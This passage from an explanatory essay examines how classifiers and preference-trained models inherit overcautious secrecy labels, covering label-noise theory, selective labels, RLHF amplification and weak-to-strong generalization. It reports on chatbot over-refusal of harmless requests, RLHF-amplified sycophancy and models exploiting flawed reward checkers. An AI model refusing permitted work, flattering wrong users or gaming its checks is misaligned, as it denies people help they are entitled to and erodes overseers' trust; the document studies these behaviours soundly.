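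Some secrets justify a very low cut-off. The Moynihan Commission itself stressed that exposing an intelligence source can be lethal, citing Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. The loss of one source may also frighten off others. If such a leak does society 1,980 units of harm and needless secrecy still does 20, the right cut-off is 1 per cent, the same one the self-interested official chose. The problem arises when officials treat the port dispute as cautiously as they should treat an agent's name.

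Not everyone accepts that officials lean far towards secrecy, or that they do so on purpose. For more than a decade before 1997, ISOO estimated that only between 1 and 10 per cent of classified documents were unnecessarily secret, and in 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the process there "fundamentally sound". *Too Many Secrets* (The American Interest, 2012) argued that the main problem is confusion over the rules, and that policymakers would resent the suggestion that they overclassify deliberately. Confusion surely explains some errors, but confused officials should release too much about as often as they withhold too much, unless something else makes withholding feel safer.

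A harder objection is that harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it an uncontroversial description of the world, but notes that people usually use it as an argument in disputes over information. That argument has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be part of some mosaic.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter from a handbook on classification, argues that a collection of truly unclassified items generally shouldn't be classified. An adversary can gather the items independently, so classifying the collection protects nothing. If the collection does reveal a secret, at least some of the items should have been classified too. The exception is a collection to which an expert has added something, such as a judgment about which items matter.

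The chapter quotes 1959 guidance on nuclear production. A single shipping record may reveal only a trivial quantity, but enough of them reveal total output, so officials should classify enough records to stop anyone from working out the total. A reader who saw just one of those records might wrongly call it overclassified.

The same reasoning leads to trouble when a guide makes only a "substantially complete" list secret, because each user has to invent a limit. The chapter repeats an old puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say whether 23 locations were classified, or 499.

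### Which mistakes form a pattern?

Nobody has sorted a large set of real classification errors by cause. The way each mechanism works does suggest what kind of error it should leave:

| Cause | Likely result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Officials withhold low-risk information on sensitive-looking subjects | Systematic |
| Copying | The same harmless fact stays secret wherever it appears | Systematic |
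| A guide entry that is too broad | Everything under the entry stays secret | Systematic |
| A guide entry that is too vague | Users draw the line in different places | Mostly random |
| Haste, with no default | Officials make scattered slips in both directions | Mostly random |
| Haste, with a preset level or "pass-fail" review | Harmless text stays secret along with whatever surrounds it | Systematic |
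| Desire for influence | Papers meant for senior readers get higher markings | Systematic |
| Concealment | Records of failure or misconduct stay secret | Systematic |

Most of these causes therefore increase secrecy and affect recognisable kinds of record, as did many of the errors the 2006 audit found.

Differences between reviewers can produce either random or systematic errors. In 2004, in response to a freedom of information request, the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out the fact that the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet drank scotch and pisco sours, although the Clinton administration had already declassified it. If an agency distributes its files at random among strict and lenient reviewers, contradictions like this will be scattered across every subject. If the strictest reviewer handles all the files on Chile, harmless information about Chile will stay secret more often than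 similar information about Peru.

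## What does a model learn from labels that are too cautious?

A model can correct some of the mistakes in its training labels, but mostly those that follow no pattern. Most of the pressures on officials seem to cause mistakes on recognisable kinds of record, so a model trained on their classification decisions may repeat many of those mistakes.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 need protection. Its officials mark 950 of those "withhold" and miss the other 50. They also give that label to 1,800 of the 9,000 harmless documents, or 20 per cent. About 65 per cent of the 2,750 documents they withhold are therefore withheld unnecessarily. That share is higher than the 2006 audit found but within the range of insiders' estimates. The officials label 8,150 documents correctly, or 81.5 per cent.

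Suppose also that the text always makes clear whether a document needs protection, that the agency's model is well fitted, and that the threshold is 0.5. A well-fitted model has not memorised individual decisions, and its score for a document matches the share of similar documents that officials withheld.

### The same number of mistakes, different results

In case A, the officials' 1,800 unnecessary markings fall at random among the harmless documents. Officials withhold 95 per cent of the documents that need protection and 20 per cent of the rest, so the model gives each document in the first group a score of 0.95 and each in the second a score of 0.2. It withholds all 1,000 documents that need protection and releases all 9,000 harmless ones. The model makes no mistakes, although the officials it learned from made 1,850, and it agrees with them only 81.5 per cent of the time.

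In case B, the 1,800 documents are all of one kind that officials always withhold, such as routine summaries of meetings with foreign diplomats. The model gives these summaries a score of 1, the documents that need protection 0.95 and the other harmless documents 0, so it withholds 2,800 documents. It corrects the officials' 50 omissions, which had no pattern, but keeps all 1,800 harmless summaries secret. It agrees with the officials on 99.5 per cent of documents.

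A perfect model would score only 81.5 per cent in case B, so developers who chose the model with the highest agreement rate would reject it. Mixed and less consistent habits give other results:

| Where the 1,800 unnecessary markings fall | Harmless documents the model withholds | Agreement with officials | Documents the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among all 9,000 harmless documents (case A) | 0 | 81.5% | 100% |
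| Half at random, half on a kind that officials always withhold | 900 | 90.5% | 91% |
| All on a kind that officials always withhold (case B) | 1,800 | 99.5% | 82% |
| All on a kind with 3,000 documents, of which officials withhold 60 per cent | 3,000 | 87.5% | 70% |

In the last row the model is worse than the officials, because they overclassify 60 per cent of the time and the threshold makes the model do so every time. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes how a saboteur could exploit this. Flipping slightly more than half the labels in chosen groups of examples can make a model get the whole of those groups wrong. If the groups hold 10 per cent of the examples, changing little more than 5 per cent of all the labels is enough. The same arithmetic applies when officials mislabel documents without intending any harm.

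High agreement can therefore mean that a model has inherited the officials' mistakes, and it is good news only if the officials were nearly always right. If officials are wrong about 1,850 documents and the model disagrees with them about only 50, it must have copied at least 1,800 of their mistakes. In general, the share of documents on which a model copies a mistake is at least the officials' error rate minus the model's disagreement rate.

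### Correcting for random mistakes

The theory of random label errors dates from the 1980s. In the simplest version, every label has the same chance *η* of being wrong, and *η* is below one half. Diochnos gives the main result:

disagreement with the labels = *η* + (1 − 2*η*) × true error rate

If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect model disagrees with 20 per cent of them, and a model that is wrong about 10 per cent of documents disagrees with 26 per cent. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels, so developers can choose between models without knowing which labels are wrong. They need more data, though, because label errors narrow the measured gap between good and bad models. In the standard guarantee, the number of examples required grows with 1/(1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the share of labels that are wrong. Compared with error-free labels, this means about 2.8 times as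 many examples at a 20 per cent error rate and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

Officials who lean towards secrecy don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), dealt with errors whose frequency depends on the correct answer but on nothing else about the document. Case A is an example. If P(sensitive | *x*) is the probability that document *x* needs protection, then

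P(label | *x*) = 0.95 × P(sensitive | *x*) + 0.2 × (1 − P(sensitive | *x*))

= 0.2 + 0.75 × P(sensitive | *x*)

where "label" means that officials marked the document "withhold". The first term covers documents that officials withhold correctly, and the second covers harmless ones that they withhold anyway.

This is a rising straight line, so documents with a higher real risk still get higher scores, even though the scores are too high for low-risk documents. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this for a common measure of ranking called AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sensitive document above a randomly chosen harmless one. The model in case A has a perfect AUC of 1, but the paper's formula gives it only about 0.67 against the officials' labels, because most of the documents marked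 "withhold" are harmless and the model doesn't tend to rank them above other harmless documents.

The equation also shows where an agency should set the threshold if it wants to withhold whatever is more likely than not to be sensitive. A document with an even chance of needing protection scores 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, so the threshold should be 0.575. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.4. The difference between the two thresholds doesn't matter in the example, because every document is clearly sensitive or clearly harmless, but with real records the uncorrected model would withhold some borderline documents that it should release.

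The correction matters much more at low thresholds, which an agency might choose because it thinks leaks do more harm than needless secrecy. Suppose it wants to withhold every document with more than a 10 per cent risk. The correct threshold for the model's score is 0.275. If the agency sets the threshold at 0.1, the model will withhold all 10,000 documents, because even a document with no risk scores 0.2.

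Developers can also make the correction by changing the penalties for mistakes during training. Natarajan and colleagues proved that, with the right weights, training on the faulty labels leads to the same decisions as training on correct ones. In case A, developers would give a weight of 0.575 to mistakes on documents labelled "release" and 0.425 to mistakes on those labelled "withhold". The "release" labels get more weight because officials were right about more than 99 per cent of the documents they released but only 35 per cent of those they withheld. In one test on artificial data with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the researchers' methods reached over 88 per cent accuracy.

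Both methods can work even when officials are very cautious. If officials withheld 60 per cent of harmless documents at random, every document would score at least 0.6, and a model with a 0.5 threshold would release nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.775 would correct this. In theory, the methods only require that the two error rates, here 60 per cent and 5 per cent, add up to less than 100 per cent.

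But developers need to know those rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) described this as the bottleneck in practice, because most existing methods either assumed the rates were known or needed correct labels, repeated labels or further assumptions to estimate them. Agencies rarely have these figures, though they could estimate them by having experts review a sample again. Menon and colleagues found that developers can do without them if the goal is to minimise the average of the classifier's false positive and false negative rates. They can then set the threshold at the share of documents that officials withheld, which is 0.275 in the example. However, an agency may not want to weight the two rates equally, and Menon and colleagues' results suggest that almost no other goal allows this shortcut.

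### When mistakes depend on content

In case B, the chance of a mistake depends on what the document is about. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula. Let *m*(*x*) be the rate at which officials miss sensitive documents like *x*, and *w*(*x*) the rate at which they withhold harmless documents like *x*. Then

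P(label | *x*) = (1 − *m*(*x*)) × P(sensitive | *x*) + *w*(*x*) × (1 − P(sensitive | *x*))

A single line no longer turns all scores back into risks, because each kind of document can have its own. Officials withhold all of the meeting summaries, so for these *w* is 1 and *m* is 0, and the formula gives a score of 1 whether a summary is harmless or dangerous. The labels therefore contain no information about the risk of these documents.

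The model also ranks documents incorrectly, giving harmless summaries a score of 1 and documents that need protection only 0.95. If the agency raises the threshold to 0.97 to release more, it will release all 1,000 sensitive documents and still withhold the 1,800 summaries. The corrected threshold of 0.575, calculated from the officials' average error rates, doesn't change which documents the agency withholds. The model's AUC is 0.999 when measured against the officials' labels, but its real AUC is 0.80.

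Mistakes that depend on content are not always this harmful. Menon and colleagues proved in 2016 that a sufficiently flexible model with a 0.5 threshold can still learn the right decisions if, for every type of document, officials make both kinds of mistake at the same rate and that rate is below one half. At any other threshold, developers would need to know the error rate for each type of document. A model can also still rank documents correctly when mistakes are concentrated on borderline cases. The researchers tested this with handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping the labels of ambiguous digits more often than those of clear ones. With about 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, two simple models still identified 94 and 96 per cent of the digits correctly.

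Some classification errors probably are like this. A vague guide causes the most trouble with documents that are hard to judge, and reviewers' disagreements about those may cancel out. Fear of blame is different because it affects low-risk documents on subjects that merely look sensitive. In the 2006 audit, the CIA had withdrawn many records only because they contained the word "intelligence", and a model could learn to do the same from that word alone.

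A better training method would not help much. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) studied what any method can achieve with only the faulty labels. They found that ordinary training works well, given enough data, on examples whose most common label is right, but that some error always remains on examples whose most common label is wrong. In case B, the most common label is wrong for the 1,800 summaries, which make up 18 per cent of all documents, and ordinary training gets all of them wrong. Zhu and colleagues' lower limit on error in the worst case is half that, or 9 per cent of all documents. A method could reach this limit if it could identify the documents with unreliable labels and guessed at random on them, but doing better would require information from outside the labels.

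More labels of the same sort do not supply that information. If the agency in case B trained its model on 100,000 documents with the same pattern, the model would predict with more confidence that meeting summaries should be withheld. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple prediction problem in which half the labels are correct and the other half contain a small error linked to an irrelevant feature. Adding more of this data does not remove the bias, but training on a growing set of correct labels does.

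Whether a mistake has a pattern also depends on what information the model has. Suppose one strict reviewer handles a random tenth of the agency's files. If the model has only the text, that reviewer's extra markings look random, as in case A. If the records also include the reviewer's initials, the model can learn to withhold any file with those initials. More information about each document normally makes a model more accurate, but it can also help the model copy mistakes.

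### What recent experiments found

Real label errors often depend on content. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test that found that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing images, depend on the image. According to the survey, methods that work on random errors can do considerably worse on such data because they confuse correct labels with incorrect ones.

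In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divided human labelling errors by source, including the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the person judging it, and passing conditions such as tiredness. They found evidence of all these in a dataset where several people had judged how pairs of sentences were related. In an archive, tiredness would produce errors like those in case A, as would differences between reviewers if the agency assigned files at random. Anything that affects every reviewer in the same way, such as an overly broad guide entry, would produce errors like those in case B. Asking a second reviewer would not reveal such an error, because both would follow the same guide.

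*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) measured inheritance directly. It used a language model to label the names in a set of texts, trained a smaller model on those labels, and tested both models on new texts. When the smaller model missed a name, the language model had also made an error at that place 79 per cent of the time. The overlap was 63 per cent when the smaller model marked a name that was not there, and 55 per cent when it assigned a name to the wrong category.

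These figures probably overstate how much the smaller model inherited. Some names are hard for any model, so two models could miss the same ones even if neither had learned from the other. The labels also came from software rather than people. But the differences between the types of error suggest that models inherit some mistakes much more readily than others.

Other experiments varied how consistently an error occurred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) made the checker accept wrong answers that fitted a certain pattern. When the checker accepted a pattern every time, training stalled at a poor level or collapsed, depending on the pattern. When it accepted one of the patterns that had caused a collapse only 80 per cent of the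 time, learning was greatly delayed but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the model stopped exploiting the pattern and learned almost normally.

According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), such experiments show that the damage depends on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. That matches the difference between cases A and B. The comparison is limited, however, because a model that writes answers can produce more and more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts, while a model that sorts old cables can't change what is in them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this research, found that systematic errors the model cannot trigger usually reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount. It also found that random errors mostly delay learning, but can leave a model permanently worse when the amount of training is fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference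 Data* (2026) argues that preference training may also absorb consistent errors.

### Nobody observes the harm from a record that stays secret

A classifier could be trained on what happened after release instead of on officials' decisions. Each cable would then be labeled "caused damage" or "caused no damage". These labels can exist only for released records.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this difficulty, which they called "the selective labels problem", in a 2017 paper. The usual example is bail. Courts want to predict whether defendants would fail to appear if released before trial. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that nobody can observe this for defendants whom the judge kept in jail. The missing cases are not a random sample, because the judge chose them.

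In the 10,000-document example, officials release 7,250 documents. If the agency could trace the consequences of every release, it might learn that 50 of those documents could do harm and 7,200 could not, but it would learn nothing about the 2,750 it withholds. This gap is manageable in case A because officials release 80 per cent of harmless documents of every kind, and a model could learn from those that the remaining 20 per cent are harmless too. In case B, officials never release a meeting summary, so a model trained on outcomes would have no examples of the documents it most needs to learn about.

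*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point about human decisions in general. The usual remedies for a biased sample work only if every kind of case has some chance of appearing in it. That condition isn't met when people always decide a certain kind of case in the way that hides the outcome. The selective labels problem is therefore worst where officials are most consistent, which is also where a model trained on their decisions is most likely to copy them.

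A difficulty specific to Case A is that reviewers may know things that are not in the text, such as whether a source named in a report is still alive. They might then release one report and withhold another that the model cannot distinguish from it. If the released report causes no trouble, the model could wrongly predict that the withheld one is safe too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that when decision-makers use information the algorithm lacks, the data usually narrow the possible error rates to a range, not a single figure. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that cases with the same recorded facts were equally likely to be released, whatever their outcome, and that every kind of case had a real chance of release.

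Past decisions are easier to use as training labels than outcomes, because agencies have a record of every decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports one set of simulations in which the outcome of a case was known only if a person had decided to take it up, as happens with calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Hiding the other outcomes made every method that relied on outcomes less accurate. It didn't affect a model that predicted the human decisions, because that model's training data was still complete. However, the model was still learning to predict what people had decided rather than the outcome.

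Leaks, mistaken releases and successful appeals show what happens when a few of the records an agency wanted to protect become public. But leakers and requesters choose those records for their own reasons, so the results may not apply to other secret records. Damage is also hard to observe. If a foreign minister becomes less frank with American diplomats, the diplomats may never find out whether the release of an old cable was the cause.

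### What changed when a model learned from patients

In one example from medicine, researchers did replace expert judgment with an outcome. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Some groups, including Black patients in the United States, report more pain than those grades would predict. The extra pain might have causes outside the knee, or it might come from something in the knee that the grades don't measure.

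Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes their data, which came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network whose main task was to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 observations from another 1,295 for testing. They then compared average pain across racial and economic groups after adjusting for severity, measured by either the radiologists' grades or the network's predictions.

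According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network trained on the new label predicted pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. Training a network only to reproduce those grades would not have led it to find this information, however closely it agreed with the radiologists. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as an unusual case of researchers designing an algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity. *Assessing Pain Research* also calls the result uncommon, because machine learning more often preserves or amplifies existing disparities.

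The experts' knowledge was still useful. The researchers also tuned the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. An agency could similarly use its reviewers' knowledge of what a document contains while finding a better label for whether releasing it would do harm.

That label is hard to find for secret cables. Patients can report pain whether a radiologist has graded their knees as healthy or badly damaged, so the researchers had an outcome for both. A cable that stays secret has no such outcome, because it could do damage only if someone released it. Serious damage from releasing a 25-year-old cable is also presumably rare, whereas pain is common enough to measure in thousands of knees. An agency could ask a second expert to judge the cable, but that would be more like getting a second radiologist's opinion than a patient's report of pain.

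## Does training on preferences make the bias better or worse?

The models described so far learn from one recorded decision per document, while preference training uses people's choices between two outputs. Its last step can make a model more one-sided than the people who trained it. The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the predominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

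Neither the State Department's models nor the Pentagon's pilot system is publicly known to have been trained on preferences about secrecy, but agencies may have other systems they haven't described. Preferences can also influence a classifier indirectly. When an agency gives a commercial chatbot its classification guide, the chatbot's developer has probably already trained it on preferences, including preferences about when to refuse requests.

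### From choices to a trained model

Take the deputy minister's remarks about the port, and suppose that they are harmless by 2037. Reviewers choose between a version of the paragraph that withholds the remarks and one that releases them, and the reward model learns to give each version a score, *r*. Developers usually assume that scores and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(reviewer prefers withholding) = e^*r*(withhold) / (e^*r*(withhold) + e^*r*(release))

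Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that reviewers prefer withholding. If they prefer it 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer it 30 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(3/7), or about −0.85.

Up to this point, the reward model contains the same information as an ordinary classifier that gives the passage a score of 0.9 or 0.3. When developers then adjust the language model to raise its scores, they include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because otherwise it could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training therefore aims to maximise

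average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the best solution when there are two possible outputs. In terms of odds, it is

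odds of withholding after training = odds before training × (odds that reviewers prefer withholding)^(1/*β*)

Suppose that the starting model withholds the remarks half the time and that *β* is 0.5. The exponent is then 2. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so a model trained on the 90 per cent preference withholds the remarks about 99 per cent of the time. With the 30 per cent preference, the odds fall from 3/7 to 9/49, and the model withholds them about 16 per cent of the time. Training has exaggerated the majority's view in both cases. A smaller *β* exaggerates it more:

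| Reviewers who prefer withholding | Model withholds, *β* = 1 | Model withholds, *β* = 0.5 | Model withholds, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Developers typically choose a *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, so the last column is the most realistic. At those values, preference training has nearly the same effect as a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, which also turns a choice made 60 per cent of the time into one made every time. But the formula assumes perfect optimisation. Developers often stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it.

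### When exaggeration helps

Exaggerating the majority's view can reduce overclassification. If reviewers favour withholding 90 per cent of the time for half of all harmless passages and 30 per cent of the time for the other half, they favour it 60 per cent of the time overall. A model trained on those preferences with a *β* of 0.1 would withhold only about 50 per cent of the passages. But if reviewers favoured withholding 60 per cent of the time for every harmless passage, the same model would withhold 98 per cent.

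The benefit is greatest when reviewers disagree at random. Slocum and colleagues cite a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time. Much of that disagreement is thought to be random, and they compare the effect of training to a majority vote.

The starting model's bias also matters. Suppose it withholds the port remarks 99 per cent of the time, although 70 per cent of reviewers prefer to release them. After training with a *β* of 0.5, the model would still withhold them about 95 per cent of the time, but with a *β* of 0.1 it would do so only 2 per cent of the time. A lighter penalty therefore removes more of the starting model's caution but also exaggerates any caution the reviewers have.

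When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses from two language models, the starting model often gave one response almost all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They changed the penalty so that the trained model would match people's preferences instead of exaggerating them, which reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29 to 41 per cent. This change would keep an agency's model from amplifying its reviewers' bias, but the model would still inherit that bias, because one that matched the reviewers perfectly would withhold the harmless port remarks 90 per cent of the time.

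The clearest evidence of amplification in real reward models concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that preference training makes a behaviour more common when outputs that show it are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

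The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers they generated, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on those questions, and the less often it agreed on the rest. The same mathematics would apply if reviewers favoured withholding instead of agreement, although Shapira and colleagues did not test that.

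In their theory, the effect of weak optimisation also depends on the average log-odds of the preferences, so a few very strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. For example, reviewers might compare ten pairs of redactions of harmless passages. In nine pairs, 60 per cent prefer the version that withholds more, and in the tenth, 99 per cent prefer the version that releases more. The log-odds in favour of withholding add up to about 3.6 for the nine mild preferences and are about −4.6 for the strong one, so the reward model would favour release on average. An agency might therefore get a less cautious model by including some cases in which too much secrecy is obviously absurd.

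Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every output that shows the unwanted behaviour. In the port example, the penalty would be 2.2, and the model would go back to withholding the remarks half the time. But developers should apply the penalty only to harmless passages, so they would first need to identify them.

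### Does the official value secrecy or fear blame?

A reward model learns what reviewers choose, whether they choose it because release would do harm or because they fear getting into trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough to tell these motives apart. They explained a person's behaviour with a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not work out the reward function, because any reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

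An official who withholds everything with more than a 5 per cent risk of harm could have any of three reasons. The official may believe that a harmful release is 19 times as bad as needless secrecy, in which case 5 per cent is the right cut-off. Or the official may believe it is only four times as bad, which would justify a cut-off of 20 per cent, but use the lower one for fear of being blamed for a leak. Or the official may want the opposite of what these decisions achieve and always pick the worst way of getting it.

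The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't rule it out. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. Other useless explanations, such as that the official wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are among the simplest of all. They argued, without a formal proof, that a realistic explanation would be more complicated than the useless ones because it has to describe many particular human biases.

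The Bradley-Terry formula avoids the problem by assuming that people usually choose the option they value more and that their errors are random. Fear of blame pushes choices consistently toward secrecy, so a reward model trained this way would record it as a preference for secrecy.

People judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. An agency could use such assumptions. For example, it could promise some reviewers that nobody would punish them for an honest mistake and see whether they released more. If they did, fear would be the obvious explanation, unless the promise had also changed how much they valued secrecy. The agency could also adopt the executive order's test as the goal, whatever its reviewers wanted. It would then need evidence about damage,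 which reviewers' choices alone don't provide.

### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

The closest evidence about preference training and excessive caution comes from chatbots. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for when a model refuses a request that "sounds harmful but is actually benign" (*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, 2026).

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to rate four responses to each of several thousand requests, some unsafe and some harmless. The annotators had detailed instructions and months of experience with similar work, but the first model trained on their ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation.

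The cause was a gap in the comparisons. Only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many refusals with good ratings as with bad ones. The reward model therefore gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1 per cent of its training examples. A redaction tool could develop the same fault even with unbiased reviewers, if they rarely saw and marked down a version that withheld a harmless passage.

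Mu and colleagues fixed the data by adding refusals as bad examples for every harmless request, then trained a second model. They compared it with one trained only to be helpful and another trained with written rules. In an evaluation by members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which response, the results were:

| Training | Harmless requests not refused | Responses free of disallowed content |
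|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human feedback on safety (second attempt) | 84.7% | 100% |
| Written rules | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Even with corrected data, the model trained on human feedback refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests. It was also the safest of the three, so some of the extra refusals may have been a side effect of preventing harmful answers. The evaluation was small, with 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a firm refusal.

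The same researchers also used XSTest, a public test from 2023 of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Of the 198 relevant questions, the human-feedback model refused 4.5 per cent and the rule-trained model 0.5 per cent. A model that fails XSTest is reacting to words rather than meaning, much as the CIA did when it withdrew records that merely contained the word "intelligence".

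*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, meaning that current models do well on nearly all of them, but one collection, OR-Bench-Hard, is an exception. A separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the collection's prompts before Anthropic's Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. An agency that put a cautious filter in front of a well-trained model could get a similar result.

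Refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Across all the prompts in that study, a simple search for refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, but judging the full responses put it at 20.9 per cent, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0 per cent and judging the full responses gave 11.5 per cent.

Developers can train models to refuse less. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a model two rewards on harmless prompts, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. It also grades responses on a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that blocks even related safe requests. A similar scale could distinguish removing one name from blacking out a whole page.

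Needless chatbot refusals resemble overclassification most closely in how they arise. Raters who blame a chatbot more for a dangerous answer than for a needless refusal are much like a supervisor who punishes leaks but not overclassification. But needless refusals are far easier to identify than needless secrecy. Anyone can see that stopping a computer program hurts nobody, whereas judging an old cable may require knowledge of a source, a treaty or another agency's operations. Chatbot users also notice a refusal and can complain, while a historian may not know that a harmless paragraph exists. Because of these differences, the experiments show that preference training can produce excessive caution, but their rates can't be used to predict how much an agency's model would withhold.

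### Can a capable model outgrow its teachers?

A strong language model already knows a lot about diplomacy and espionage before it sees a single decision from a reviewer. It might work out what reviewers are trying to protect and do it better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using small models as the teachers and larger models as the students. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

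(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between its teacher's performance and the performance it would have reached by learning from correct labels. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its teacher was a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. It closed nearly 80 per cent with an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. But when the task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred, students usually closed only about 10 per cent. Reward models perform this same task, so the result is discouraging for preference training.

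By this measure, the model in the earlier 10,000-document example that learned from officials' random mistakes recovers the whole gap, while the one that learned from their habit of withholding meeting summaries recovers about 3 per cent.

Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. When they made the teacher's errors random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the teacher so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on it. In another test, they added the teacher's answer to the text of every question. Ordinary training recovered almost none of the gap, compared with around 20 per cent on the original tasks, and the confidence method recovered about 5 per cent, compared with 80. A cable's original secrecy markings could have a similar effect if reviewers usually follow them.

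More hopefully, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. However, the researchers warned that this might not hold with human teachers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

Later work supports the distinction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reports that theorists have found that a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. An agency might do better to train a classifier on the decisions of a reviewer who makes scattered mistakes than on those of a slightly more accurate reviewer who always withholds the same harmless material.

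*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied misleading associations, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. It found that student models could fail to improve on their teachers, even with unlimited examples, when unusual cases made up a different share of the student's data than of the teacher's. The gain tended to shrink as this difference grew. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about helped consistently across ten pairs of models. This might not help with secrecy, because a model trained by officials who always withhold meeting summaries would be most confident about those documents.

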